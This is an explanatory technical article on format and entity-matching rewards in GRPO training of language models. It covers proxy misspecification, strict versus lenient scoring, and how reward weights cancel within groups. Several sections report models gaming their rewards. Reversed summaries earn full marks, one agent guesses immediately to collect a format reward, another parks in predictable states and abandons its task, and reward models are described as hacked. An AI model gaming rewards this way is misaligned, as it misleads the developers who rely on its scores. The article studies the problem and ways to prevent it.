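# How language models game format and entity-matching rewards in automated pipelines

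## What format and entity rewards are and how they train a model

Format rewards and entity rewards are scores that developers use to train language models on properties a short script can check. A format reward goes to any output with the required layout, such as particular tags or a boxed final answer, whatever the content. An entity reward goes to any output that mentions the expected names of people, places, works or other things. An output can earn both rewards and still be wrong. Developers use them mostly in automated pipelines, where programs run one after another and a language model carries out one or more of the steps, called components, such as writing a search query or summarising the documents it returns. The next program usually needs a fixed layout and often needs particular names, so developers have good practical reasons to score both.

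Take an invented news summariser. It reads an article and must return JSON (a text format with labelled fields that other programs can parse) containing a one-sentence summary and a list of the people involved. The article reports that Ana Duarte, a finance minister, resigned after Paul Lindqvist, an auditor, reported that her ministry had overstated tax receipts. The component returns this:

```
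{"summary": "Paul Lindqvist resigned after Ana Duarte reported overstated tax receipts.",
 "people": ["Ana Duarte", "Paul Lindqvist"]}
```

The JSON parses, both fields are present and both people appear. The summary has the wrong person resigning.

Two checkers passed this output. A checker is a program that scores an output by a fixed rule, without understanding it. Here, one checks the JSON and the other looks for the names. Their combined score is the proxy, a measure used in place of the goal. The goal was a true summary that the next program can read, but the proxy doesn't measure whether the summary is true.

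In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r\*(x, y) for what the developers want from an output y to a prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy. They call the proxy misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from r\*. They attribute the problem to compression, in which a checker maps many different behaviours to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same. The correct summary of the Duarte affair and the reversed one both get full marks, so a training method that receives only the marks cannot favour the correct one.

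### What the common checks measure

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sources of reward for language models into reward models trained on preference data, language models acting as judges, and rules. Format and entity rewards are usually rules, which vary considerably in how much of an output they check.

| Signal | What the checker computes | What it detects | What it misses |
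|---|---|---|---|
| Tags and schemas | Whether the required tags or fields are present and well formed | Output that the next program cannot parse | The content of the fields |
| Keyword and length constraints | Whether listed words occur; how long the text is | Missing terms, overlong text | Whether the keywords make sense where they stand |
| Exact match | Whether the normalised answer equals a reference answer | Short answers in the expected wording | Correct answers in other wording |
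| Containment match | Whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the output | A correct answer inside a longer sentence | Negation, and hedges that list several answers |
| Token F1 | Word overlap with a reference text | Partial agreement in vocabulary | Word order, who did what, and paraphrase |
| Entity match | Whether the expected names occur | Omitted people, places or works | What the text asserts about them |

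Token F1 is the least obvious of these. Precision P is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that the output covers, and the score is 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the reference summary is "Ana Duarte resigned after Paul Lindqvist reported overstated tax receipts." The reversed summary uses exactly the same ten words, so P, R and F1 all equal 1. "The finance minister quit when an auditor found inflated revenue figures" is true, shares no word with the reference, and scores 0. (Researchers have used overlap scores as rewards for summarisers all the same.)

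Exact match rejects both of those sentences, so it suits short answers better than summaries. For the question "Who resigned?" it accepts "Ana Duarte" and rejects "Duarte". Containment match, which some papers call cover exact match, allows extra words, so it also accepts "either Ana Duarte or Paul Lindqvist".

Small choices in the code also matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a typical pair of checkers. The format checker returns 1.0 if the whole response consists of a reasoning block inside one pair of tags and an answer block inside another, and 0.0 otherwise. This is a strict format reward, so a single sentence after the last tag reduces the score to 0.0. Yet two empty pairs of tags earn the full 1.0, because the pattern accepts any text between the tags, including none. The correctness checker begins with an extractor, the code that picks the final answer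 out of the model's text before scoring. The extractor takes only the text between the answer tags, so a correct answer outside them scores 0. The checker then trims the spaces and tests whether the extracted text is identical to the reference answer.

### How GRPO turns a score into training

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When a checker supplies the reward, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The usual RLVR method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. According to Roitman, most open-source training frameworks have since made it their default. GRPO works in four steps.

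1. For one prompt, the model generates a group of G rollouts. A rollout is one complete output, including any tool calls.
2. The checkers give each rollout i a reward R_i.
3. The training program computes each rollout's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

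4. It then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing a probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

Roitman's example is a group of five answers to a maths problem, three right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right answer has an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. The same numbers apply if the news summariser writes five summaries and three earn reward 1 by passing both checks. If one of those three names the wrong person as having resigned, it still gets the same +0.82 as the two true ones, and the update makes it more likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage,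 so the false words "Lindqvist resigned" get the same +0.82 as the closing brace of the JSON.

The advantage depends only on how a rollout compares with the others for its prompt, so GRPO runs often draw far more samples per prompt than earlier methods did, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO does not need that network because it uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. However, if every rollout in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Roitman therefore advises developers to keep only prompts that the current model passes 20 to 80 per cent of the time, and to filter again every 500 steps as the model improves.

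*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO amplifies the model's probability of success relative to the reference model, where success means satisfying the verifiable reward. For the summariser, the theorem therefore guarantees more outputs that parse and contain the names, but it doesn't cover how many of them are true.

### Where the accuracy-plus-format reward comes from

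Most recipes that reward format add it to a reward for the answer:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + w \, R_{\text{format}}$$

The pattern for these rewards comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek used a template that instructed the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one in mathematics, or whether the code passed test cases in programming. The format reward encouraged the model to enclose its reasoning in the designated tags so that people could find and analyse it. In mathematics problems, the model also had to give its final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that a rule could reliably locate and check it.

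Later accounts tend to get the weight w wrong. DeepSeek added the two rewards with the same weight, so w = 1. There may be good reasons to keep a format weight of 0.1 in a training script, but that value did not come from R1. Roitman uses 1.0 for correctness, 0.3 for format and 0.1 for length in one example, and a bonus of 0.5 for a boxed answer in another. Roitman also describes R1's training as using binary correctness rewards, which leaves out the format term. The weight matters because it determines how a well-formatted wrong answer ranks against a badly formatted right one.

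The run was large, with 16 rollouts per question, 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This is strong evidence for training on checkable answers, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the format reward, because the run rewarded format and correct answers together.

DeepSeek later added another surface reward, the proportion of words in the target language, because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) reports a test of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward kept the language consistent throughout training, whereas consistency gradually declined without it. Mathematics scores held up with the reward, but coding scores fell slightly.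 DeepSeek accepted this loss to make the text more readable, which is reasonable when the developer has measured both effects.

### Gaming, and two things that resemble it

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description of the general problem, in which an agent meets the letter of its objective without achieving the outcome the designer wanted. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so it went in circles hitting the same ones. The boat example is closer to a format reward, because its designers had also added a reward for a step toward the real objective. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the task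 specification rather than the learning algorithm, which worked as it should.

Such behaviour is usually called reward hacking when a model learns it in training, and metric gaming when it results from developers tuning a system to an evaluation. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the law to a 1984 work by Goodhart. According to Wang and colleagues, a higher proxy score usually goes with better work early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs whose scores no longer reflect their quality. DeepSeek saw this with a learned reward model for helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while the trained model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek had kept learned reward models out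 of R1-Zero's reasoning training because it had seen them hacked at scale. Fixed rules are harder to fool in that way, but Roitman still lists "format gaming", correct layout without correct content, first among their pitfalls.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies (all the ways of choosing outputs with some randomness), this holds only if the proxy or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a target. Unhackable pairs in which neither reward is constant do exist for restricted sets of policies, so the result is not an argument against using checkers. But developers can't rely on one more check to make a reward unhackable, and Yang and colleagues point out that every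 extra term in a reward is also one more thing to exploit.

Not every bad output with a good score is a case of gaming. The summariser may confuse Duarte and Lindqvist because it is a small model that loses track of long sentences. One way to separate inability from gaming is to ask whether training against a checker that tests who resigned would fix the errors. If it would, the old reward was the problem. If not, the model lacks the ability, and changing the reward alone won't help much. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests a more practical comparison, with the model before training. It counts a case as reward hacking only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Suppose the summariser reversed roles in 20 of 100 articles before training. If it still does so in 20 afterwards, with better JSON, the training has not hacked the reward in this sense; if the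 figure is 35, it has. This definition is stricter than that of Krakovna and colleagues, which requires no decline, and has the advantage that a developer can test it.

When a checker rejects correct answers, the low scores make the model look worse than it is. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from the company Bespoke Labs, which was filtering worked solutions to mathematics problems that R1 had generated. A rule-based check kept 25 per cent of the solutions, while a language model, GPT-4o-mini, kept 73 per cent when used as the judge instead. The judge may have accepted some wrong solutions, but unless it was very lax, the rule was rejecting a large share of the correct ones. Used as a reward, a rule like that would lower the probability of correct solutions written in notation it could not match. The model could then raise its score by learning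 the accepted notation, without getting better at mathematics or gaming the reward.

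## Deciding whether to reward format at all

If the news summariser writes "Here is the summary you asked for" above its JSON, a standard parser stops with an error, and the pipeline loses the summary even if it is true. How often models make such format errors depends on the format. In *ReFF*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested small open models on ten tasks, each with its own format checker. LLaMA-3-8B followed the required format in 84.8 per cent of outputs when tagging the names in a text, but in 21.6 per cent when splitting captions into blocks of at most two lines, with at most 42 characters a line.

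A developer who sees a figure like the second one will want to reward format. The reward might improve the model's answers, or it might only put the same answers where the extractor can find them. Ordinary accuracy scores often don't distinguish between these two effects.

### Strict and lenient scoring

Strict scoring credits an answer only if it appears in the required slot, such as between the answer tags. Lenient scoring credits it anywhere in the output. The tag rate is the share of outputs that fill the slot, whether or not the answer is correct.

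Suppose a component answers 100 questions about the news. It gets 60 right, but it remembers the answer tags only half the time, whether it is right or wrong. Its lenient accuracy is 60 per cent and its strict accuracy 30 per cent. The developer then trains it with a format reward until it always uses the tags. It still gets 60 right, so lenient accuracy hasn't moved, but strict accuracy has doubled to 60 per cent. As a rule of thumb,

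$$\text{strict accuracy} \approx \text{lenient accuracy} \times \text{tag rate}$$

which gives 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 before training and 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.60 after it.

The doubling is useful because the next program now receives twice as many right answers. But the developer could perhaps have achieved the same gain by rewriting the extractor, and would be wrong to report that the component had become better at answering questions. Lenient scores can also be wrong, because an extractor that accepts the last number in the text will sometimes pick up a number from the intermediate steps instead of the answer.

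### How much of a measured gain is format

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured all three quantities in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A rollout earned 1 if the final number was correct and appeared inside answer tags or a box, and 0 otherwise. After training, strict accuracy was 0.13 higher and lenient accuracy 0.03 higher on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. On GSM8K, they were 0.23 and 0.05 higher. On both sets, lenient accuracy rose by less than a quarter as much as strict accuracy.

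This reward required both a correct answer and the wrapper, so the experiment does not test a format-only reward. If anything, that makes the result more striking, because most of what the strict scorer measured was layout even though wrong answers received no reward.

The same study has some causal evidence. Du and colleagues looked for internal features (directions in the model's activity that correspond to recognisable parts of the text) that training had strengthened, and found mostly arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, step boundaries and LaTeX delimiters. Adding those features to the original model during generation, without any training, raised the tag rate from 0.092 to 0.600. Strict accuracy rose from 0.050 to 0.192, close to the trained model's 0.175. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.275 to 0.333, with overlapping confidence intervals.

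Longer training improved the answers. After 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the base model, and the tag rate reached 0.983. Strict accuracy was also 0.408 by then, so any further gain would have required better answers. About 86 per cent of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, which suggests that a developer who stops early and looks only at strict accuracy will mostly be measuring format.

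Other groups have seen the same pattern. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites a study of GRPO runs in which most of the gain on the training domain came from strict accuracy catching up with lenient accuracy. It also cites Xiaomi's language-model team, which reported that the first steps of reinforcement learning mainly adapted their model to the answer extraction function. But it cites another study that controlled the prompt format given to each model and found that part of the gain remained.

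### Format-only rewards as a control

A more direct test is to reward format alone and measure how much of the gain it reproduces. Chaudhry (2026) did this in *Is It RL or Data?*, which compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a method that samples many outputs and trains on the correct ones. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was a family of counting puzzles with a single integer answer. Two control runs changed only the reward, keeping the same GRPO recipe, prompts and random seed. One rewarded any output that finished within the length limit and stated an explicit final answer, right or wrong. The other assigned rewards by coin toss.

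| Reward in training | Test puzzles, most likely output (%) | Test puzzles, sampled outputs (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 42.5 | 88.0 |
| Correct answer | 78.7 | 77.1 (mean of three runs) | 92.7 (mean of three runs) |
| Format only | 63.7 | 60.3 | 93.2 |
| Random | 47.7 | 33.6 | 85.0 |

Under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, training with the correctness reward raised accuracy by 11.4 points, while training with the format-only reward lowered it by 3.6. Chaudhry ran each control only once, and re-evaluating a model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so the loss may be smaller than it looks, but the format-only reward's failure to improve accuracy is harder to attribute to noise.

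The format reward did better in the other two columns. It raised sampled accuracy by almost 18 points, and on GSM8K it did as well as the correctness reward. It probably helped because a base model, when sampled, often keeps writing without concluding, and a reward for concluding discourages that. The share of sampled outputs with an explicit final answer rose from 77 to 99 per cent. The answers had not simply moved to where the scorer could find them, since Chaudhry's scorer was lenient and looked for an answer line, then a box, then the last integer anywhere.

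This makes the format-only run a useful control for anyone training on correctness. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised sampled accuracy on the puzzles to between 51 and 54 per cent, but the format-only run reached 60.3 per cent, so Chaudhry does not separate that gain from the effect of formatting. Rewarding only format does not always help, and in one small GSM8K run it destroyed accuracy.

In *Nautile-370M* (Chenebaux, 2026), the first stage of reinforcement learning was meant to make a 371-million-parameter model's output format consistent. After 1,200 steps the outputs were cleaner, and accuracy on GSM8K had risen from 27.98 to 28.96 per cent. That is 13 more correct answers on 1,319 test problems, a gain that chance could easily produce. Chenebaux concludes that format alignment and reasoning are largely separate objectives at this scale. The result is easy to over-read, because the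 stage did not reward format alone. A larger language model judged the reasoning, the answer and the following of instructions, with the answer weighted most heavily. The result shows that a model's layout can improve a good deal while its arithmetic hardly changes, even when the judge also scores the answers.

### When the right answer is in the wrong format

A strict score can also fall to zero while a model gets better at mathematics. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and conversation. They compared their own method, in which an AI agent chooses or writes a reward function for each query, with several fixed rewards, including three learned reward models. The instructions asked for four hash signs before GSM8K answers and a box around answers to Hendrycks-MATH, a set of competition problems.

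After training with any of the three learned reward models, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 31.99 to 0.00. Feng and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that the trained models now boxed their answers on both GSM8K and Hendrycks-MATH. With one of the reward models, the Hendrycks-MATH score rose from 19.8 to 72.6. A model that solves nearly three-quarters of those problems is very unlikely to have lost the ability to do grade-school arithmetic, so the zero on GSM8K almost certainly reflects where the model put its answers.

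Feng and colleagues call this format hacking, which is only partly right. The reward models did fail to enforce an instruction, and the trained models did stop following it. But "hacking" implies that the behaviour earned more reward, and the outputs alone cannot show whether a boxed GSM8K answer scored higher than one after hash signs. Training may have made boxes more likely on one dataset, and this change may have spread to the other. The test in *Correlated Proxies* is whether true reward fell below the base model's, and the result depends on the goal. If the goal is correct arithmetic, true reward probably did not fall, and rescoring the same outputs leniently would settle the matter. Performance did collapse if the goal includes following the format instruction.

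This failure is total for a pipeline that extracts the answer at the hash signs. One remedy in the same study was to base the mathematics reward on a numeric match against the reference answer, as in the test. With that reward, Qwen3-8B reached 95.30 on GSM8K without a separate reward for the hash signs.

### The case for format rewards without answers

The best argument for rewarding format is that it sometimes works nearly as well as rewarding correctness, and needs no reference answers. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained several models with GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems under different rewards. Their format-only reward was 1 if the answer was well-formed mathematics and 0 otherwise. A second version added a reward for length:

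$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & 0 \le x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x - p}{1 - p}\right)^2 & p < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

Here x is the output's length as a share of the maximum, and p is the preferred value of x, normally 0.5. An output of half the maximum length receives a reward of 1, and one that reaches the maximum receives −1. A badly formatted output receives at most 0 in total.

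The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500 and two school competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker version) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
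| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

These gains are large for rewards that don't depend on whether an answer is right. Xin and colleagues think training brought out ability that the models already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.0 per cent of MATH-500 at least once in 64 attempts, and after training with any of the rewards the figure was between 94.0 and 94.4. Training had made the first attempt more reliable without widening the range of problems the model could solve. Du and colleagues found something similar with 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

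The latent-ability reading is plausible, but that ability may be partly memory. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard benchmarks even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong, and proposes that such training activates stored answers. But Xin and colleagues found that on three other test sets, two of them released after the Qwen2.5 models, average accuracy rose from 5.2 to 14.6 with the format-only reward and to 18.8 with a reward for both format and length. Memorised benchmark answers can't easily explain these gains, or those in other model families.

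Extractability explains more of the gain. Xin and colleagues also tested the 7B model on MATH-500 with sampled outputs instead of greedy decoding. Without any training, sampling raised its accuracy from 50.8 to 61.7 per cent. The format-only reward then raised it to 70.1 per cent, while the share of well-formatted outputs rose from 87.3 to 96.3 per cent. If only well-formatted outputs could score, the share of those that were correct rose from about 71 to 73 per cent, compared with 78 per cent under the correctness reward. So the format reward mostly produced more outputs that could score, while the correctness reward also made those outputs more likely to be correct.

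The training curves support this. For the first 15 steps, the format-only and correctness runs on the 7B model were almost indistinguishable, and those steps accounted for about 85 per cent of the improvement. After that, the format-only run barely improved. Adding the length reward raised scores past this plateau and gave the 7B model an apparent advantage over the correctness run (56.8 against 53.0). But more than half of that gap comes from two extra problems solved on AIME, which has only 30. Length rewards are also easy to get wrong. When Xin and colleagues tried an earlier scheme that combined a correctness reward with one that rose linearly with length, outputs grew, and 52.9 per cent of them hit the length limit by step 54.

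How far this carries over to another component depends on what its model has already learned. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, on synthetic word problems with either correct or random rewards. The earliest checkpoints barely improved with either. Later ones improved with correct rewards, but random rewards led to high accuracy only in some runs on checkpoints from mid-training, a late phase of the model's original training. Xin and colleagues also expect limited gains where the base model is weak at the task. A developer without reference answers has good reason to try a format reward on a model that does the task well but formats its output poorly. The developer should still check the model against a few hundred labelled examples, because the reward cannot show when the gains have stopped.

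### Alternatives and what they cost

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) follows DeepSeek-R1-Zero in adding a binary format reward to its accuracy reward. Before copying this, a developer should measure the untrained component's tag rate and lenient accuracy. If nearly every output already parses, a format reward has little to improve.

**Rewarding correctness alone** can also teach the format, provided the extractor looks only in the required slot. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) trained a base model this way and found that it quickly learned the answer tags. Its prompt already made well-formed outputs likely, which matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. Du and colleagues' base model had a strict accuracy of only 0.05. If every problem had that chance of success, about two-thirds of groups of eight rollouts would contain no success.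 In practice the share would be higher, because successes cluster on the easier problems.

A format reward can also harm training. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compared a reward for correctness alone with one that gave −1 to any output without a boxed answer. Many base models couldn't follow the format at first, so the penalty hit many correct answers, and training could collapse. In *FrameThinker* (2025), a system that answers questions about long videos by requesting frames, the model learned to collect the format reward by guessing immediately, because requesting frames risked a format error. The developers dropped the format reward. Malformed requests were already penalized, since they ended the attempt and forfeited the accuracy reward.

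**A more tolerant extractor** takes less work than any training. An early version of Chaudhry's scorer required an exact answer line. Across 49,600 outputs, it marked 3,326 correct answers wrong, some only because the line was in bold. A tolerant extractor helps only when the developer controls the program that reads the model's output, and each extra pattern it accepts makes it more likely to extract the wrong text.

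**Examples in the prompt** can produce much of the same improvement as training. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, a few worked examples raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, against 0.760 for the trained model without examples. On MATH-500 they closed much less of the gap, reaching 0.452 against 0.614. The examples also lengthen every prompt, which raises the cost of each call.

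**Supervised warm-up** means fine-tuning on correctly formatted examples before any reinforcement learning. The results depend heavily on where the examples come from. When Xin and colleagues fine-tuned their 7B model on reference solutions, sampled accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 61.7 to 51.3, presumably because the solutions pulled the model towards a different way of solving problems. The share of well-formatted outputs hardly changed. When they instead repeatedly sampled from the model and trained it on its own well-formatted outputs, accuracy rose to 71.3, about the same as with the format-only reward. This method needs a format checker but no reward weights.

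**Decoding restricted to a grammar** needs no training. At each step the software blocks every token that would break the schema, and the model chooses among the rest. The output is then guaranteed to parse unless it hits the length limit. The developer needs access to the model's token probabilities, or a provider that offers the feature. A free-text reasoning field should normally come before the answer field, because otherwise the model has to answer before it has written any reasoning.

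With a separate formatting step, the component writes freely, and a script or a second, usually smaller model copies the answer into the required layout. The developer can then train the first component on content alone. The extra step adds a call for each output and a new source of error, since a model that copies an answer may also change it. The developer can estimate how often this happens by comparing the two texts on a sample of outputs.

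The case for a format reward is strongest when layout is a large part of the task and examples are scarce. On the caption task, Yao and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B with +1 for a correct layout and −1 for an incorrect one, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Without any labelled data, the share of correct layouts rose from 21.6 to 95.0 per cent, while F1 against the reference captions fell only from 47.3 to 46.4. With labelled examples, they fine-tuned first and then applied the format reward, which gave 75.5 per cent correct layouts and an F1 of 61.6. The model trained without labels is more useful if the next program rejects every overlong line, despite its lower F1, but the fine-tuned model is clearly better if that program can re-wrap lines itself.

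## Combining format with correctness in one reward

A developer who has reference answers can reward correctness and format together, usually by adding a weighted score for each. Under GRPO, weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for format make a correct answer count more than twice as much as a correctly formatted one in some groups of rollouts, but not in others.

### Two groups worked by hand

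Take eight rollouts for one prompt, with the reward

$$R = 0.7 \times \text{correct} + 0.3 \times \text{format}$$

where each checker returns 1 or 0. The prompt is hard, and none of the eight answers is correct, but four have the right tags. Those four earn 0.3 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is also 0.15, so the advantages are

$$\frac{0.3 - 0.15}{0.15} = +1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - 0.15}{0.15} = -1$$

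Now cut the format weight to 0.01. The rewards become 0.01 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation both become 0.005, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. GRPO divides the small reward by its own small spread, so the weight cancels. (Code that computes the standard deviation with n − 1 gives ±0.94, again for either weight. Most code also adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which only matters if the weight is about as tiny.)

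The weight starts to matter once a group contains a correct rollout. Suppose one rollout is correct and well formatted, four are wrong and well formatted, and three are wrong and badly formatted. With weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for format, the rewards are 1.0, 0.3 and 0 respectively. Across the eight rollouts, the mean is 0.275 and the standard deviation is about 0.307. The table gives the advantages for this group under four rewards, including the equal weights that DeepSeek-R1 used.

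| Reward | Correct, formatted (1 rollout) | Wrong, formatted (4) | Wrong, unformatted (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 correct + 0.3 format | +2.36 | +0.08 | −0.90 |
| 0.99 correct + 0.01 format | +2.65 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| correct + format, equal weights | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| correct × format | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

With the 0.7/0.3 sum, the update makes the four wrong answers very slightly more likely. With equal weights it does so in earnest, since four advantages of 0.38 add up to 1.51, not far below the 1.89 of the single correct answer. A wrong but tidy rollout gains whenever its reward is above the group's mean. If c is the share of correct rollouts, f the share of well-formatted ones, and w_c and w_f the two weights, that happens when

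$$w_f\,(1 - f) > w_c\, c$$

In the mixed group, the left side is 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.113 and the right side is 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.088. A small enough format weight would reverse this inequality, but not when c is zero, because then any positive format weight makes the left side larger.

On hard prompts, where a group may contain no correct rollouts, the format term can supply the whole signal at full strength, whatever weight the developer chose. Such groups are common. Even if a model solves a prompt 20 per cent of the time, about one in six groups of eight rollouts contains no correct one. Whether this does any harm depends on what else the well-formatted rollouts have in common. If they differ from the others only in their tags, the model learns to use the tags, which lets the extractor find its next correct answer. But some rollouts may be well formatted because they are short guesses, and rewarding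 those teaches the model to guess.

### Evidence that the weight cancels in practice

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation with a different side reward. Qwen3 models played ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. They also earned a small reward, multiplied by a coefficient λ, for improving their predictions of what they would see next. At the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 49.5 per cent of tasks without the side reward, but between 0 and 1 per cent with it, at each of three values of λ from 0.01 to 0.1. The model had settled into situations that it could predict perfectly but where it made no progress on the task.

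In groups where every attempt failed, the advantages reached ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2 at the three values of λ, with no trend across the tenfold range. They could exceed 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight rollouts, because Wang's training code pooled every step of four long attempts, up to 200 samples. When Wang kept the side reward but removed the division by the standard deviation, success returned to 51.6 per cent.

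A format reward is probably less dangerous than Wang's prediction reward, because a model can finish learning it. Once all eight rollouts have the right tags, the format term adds the same amount to every reward, so subtracting the mean removes it and leaves only correctness. Wang's prediction reward kept varying from step to step, so it never dropped out. Wang's side reward for stated confidence soon became the same for every rollout, and that run finished level with the baseline. This comparison is reassuring only if the model can learn to comply fully with the format. If it gets a long schema right half the time, the format reward will keep differing between rollouts, and GRPO will amplify those differences.

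The same thing happens when all the answers are equally good. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) gave each rollout +1 or −1 according to whether it agreed with the group's majority answer. Among those that agreed, they added or subtracted at most 0.05 for a property of the model's token probabilities. An adjustment that small can never lift a minority answer above a majority one. But they point out that when every rollout agrees, the adjustment's coefficient approximately cancels, so the adjustment alone decides which rollouts the update favours, despite its small size.

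When all eight answers to a prompt are correct, the developer may want format to decide which are reinforced, since the tidy ones are better. *SAW* (2026) tracked GRPO with equal weights on ToolRL, a training recipe for calling external tools. The correctness reward levelled off quickly and its variation fell almost to zero, while the format reward kept varying for most of training. Once correctness had nearly stopped varying, much of the signal must have come from format. That is harmless on prompts where correctness levelled off because the tool calls were right. But on hard prompts where all the rollouts failed in the same way, training favors the better-formatted failures.

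### Multiplying, and gating instead

Multiplying the two rewards gives a nonzero reward only to answers that are both correct and well formatted. In the mixed group, all seven wrong rollouts get an advantage of −0.38, so improving the format of a wrong answer makes no difference. But in the group with no correct answer, all eight rewards are 0, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Early in training, when a model rarely puts a correct answer in the right place, this can happen on most prompts.

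In one of its runs, Wang kept GRPO's usual division but discarded every group in which all attempts failed, which is in effect what a multiplied reward does. The run avoided the collapse but ended at 39.6 per cent, about ten points below the run with no side reward. Wang attributes the gap partly to lost data, because the filter removed between 23 and 77 per cent of the samples at each step.

Multiplication also penalizes correct answers for their layout. Suppose the mixed group had a second correct rollout that lacked its tags, and the correctness checker could find answers outside them. The product gives this rollout 0 and an advantage of −0.38, the same as a wrong answer. The 0.7/0.3 sum gives it 0.7 and an advantage of +1.07. If the checker looks only between the tags, the rollout fails both checks and the sum gives it 0 too. SimpleRL-Zoo's penalty for unboxed answers could make training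 collapse because it punished correct answers for their layout.

A gate avoids the second problem. It is a factor that lets secondary rewards count only to the extent that the answer is correct:

$$R = \text{correct} \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times \text{format})$$

A correct answer with bad tags now earns 0.7, one with good tags earns 1.0, and every wrong answer earns 0. In the changed group, the correct but untidy rollout has an advantage of +1.30 and the wrong ones −0.57, tidy or not. The gate still teaches nothing when no rollout is correct. (It can also be smooth, as in the search agent that Verma (2026) describes in *What Broke & Why*.)

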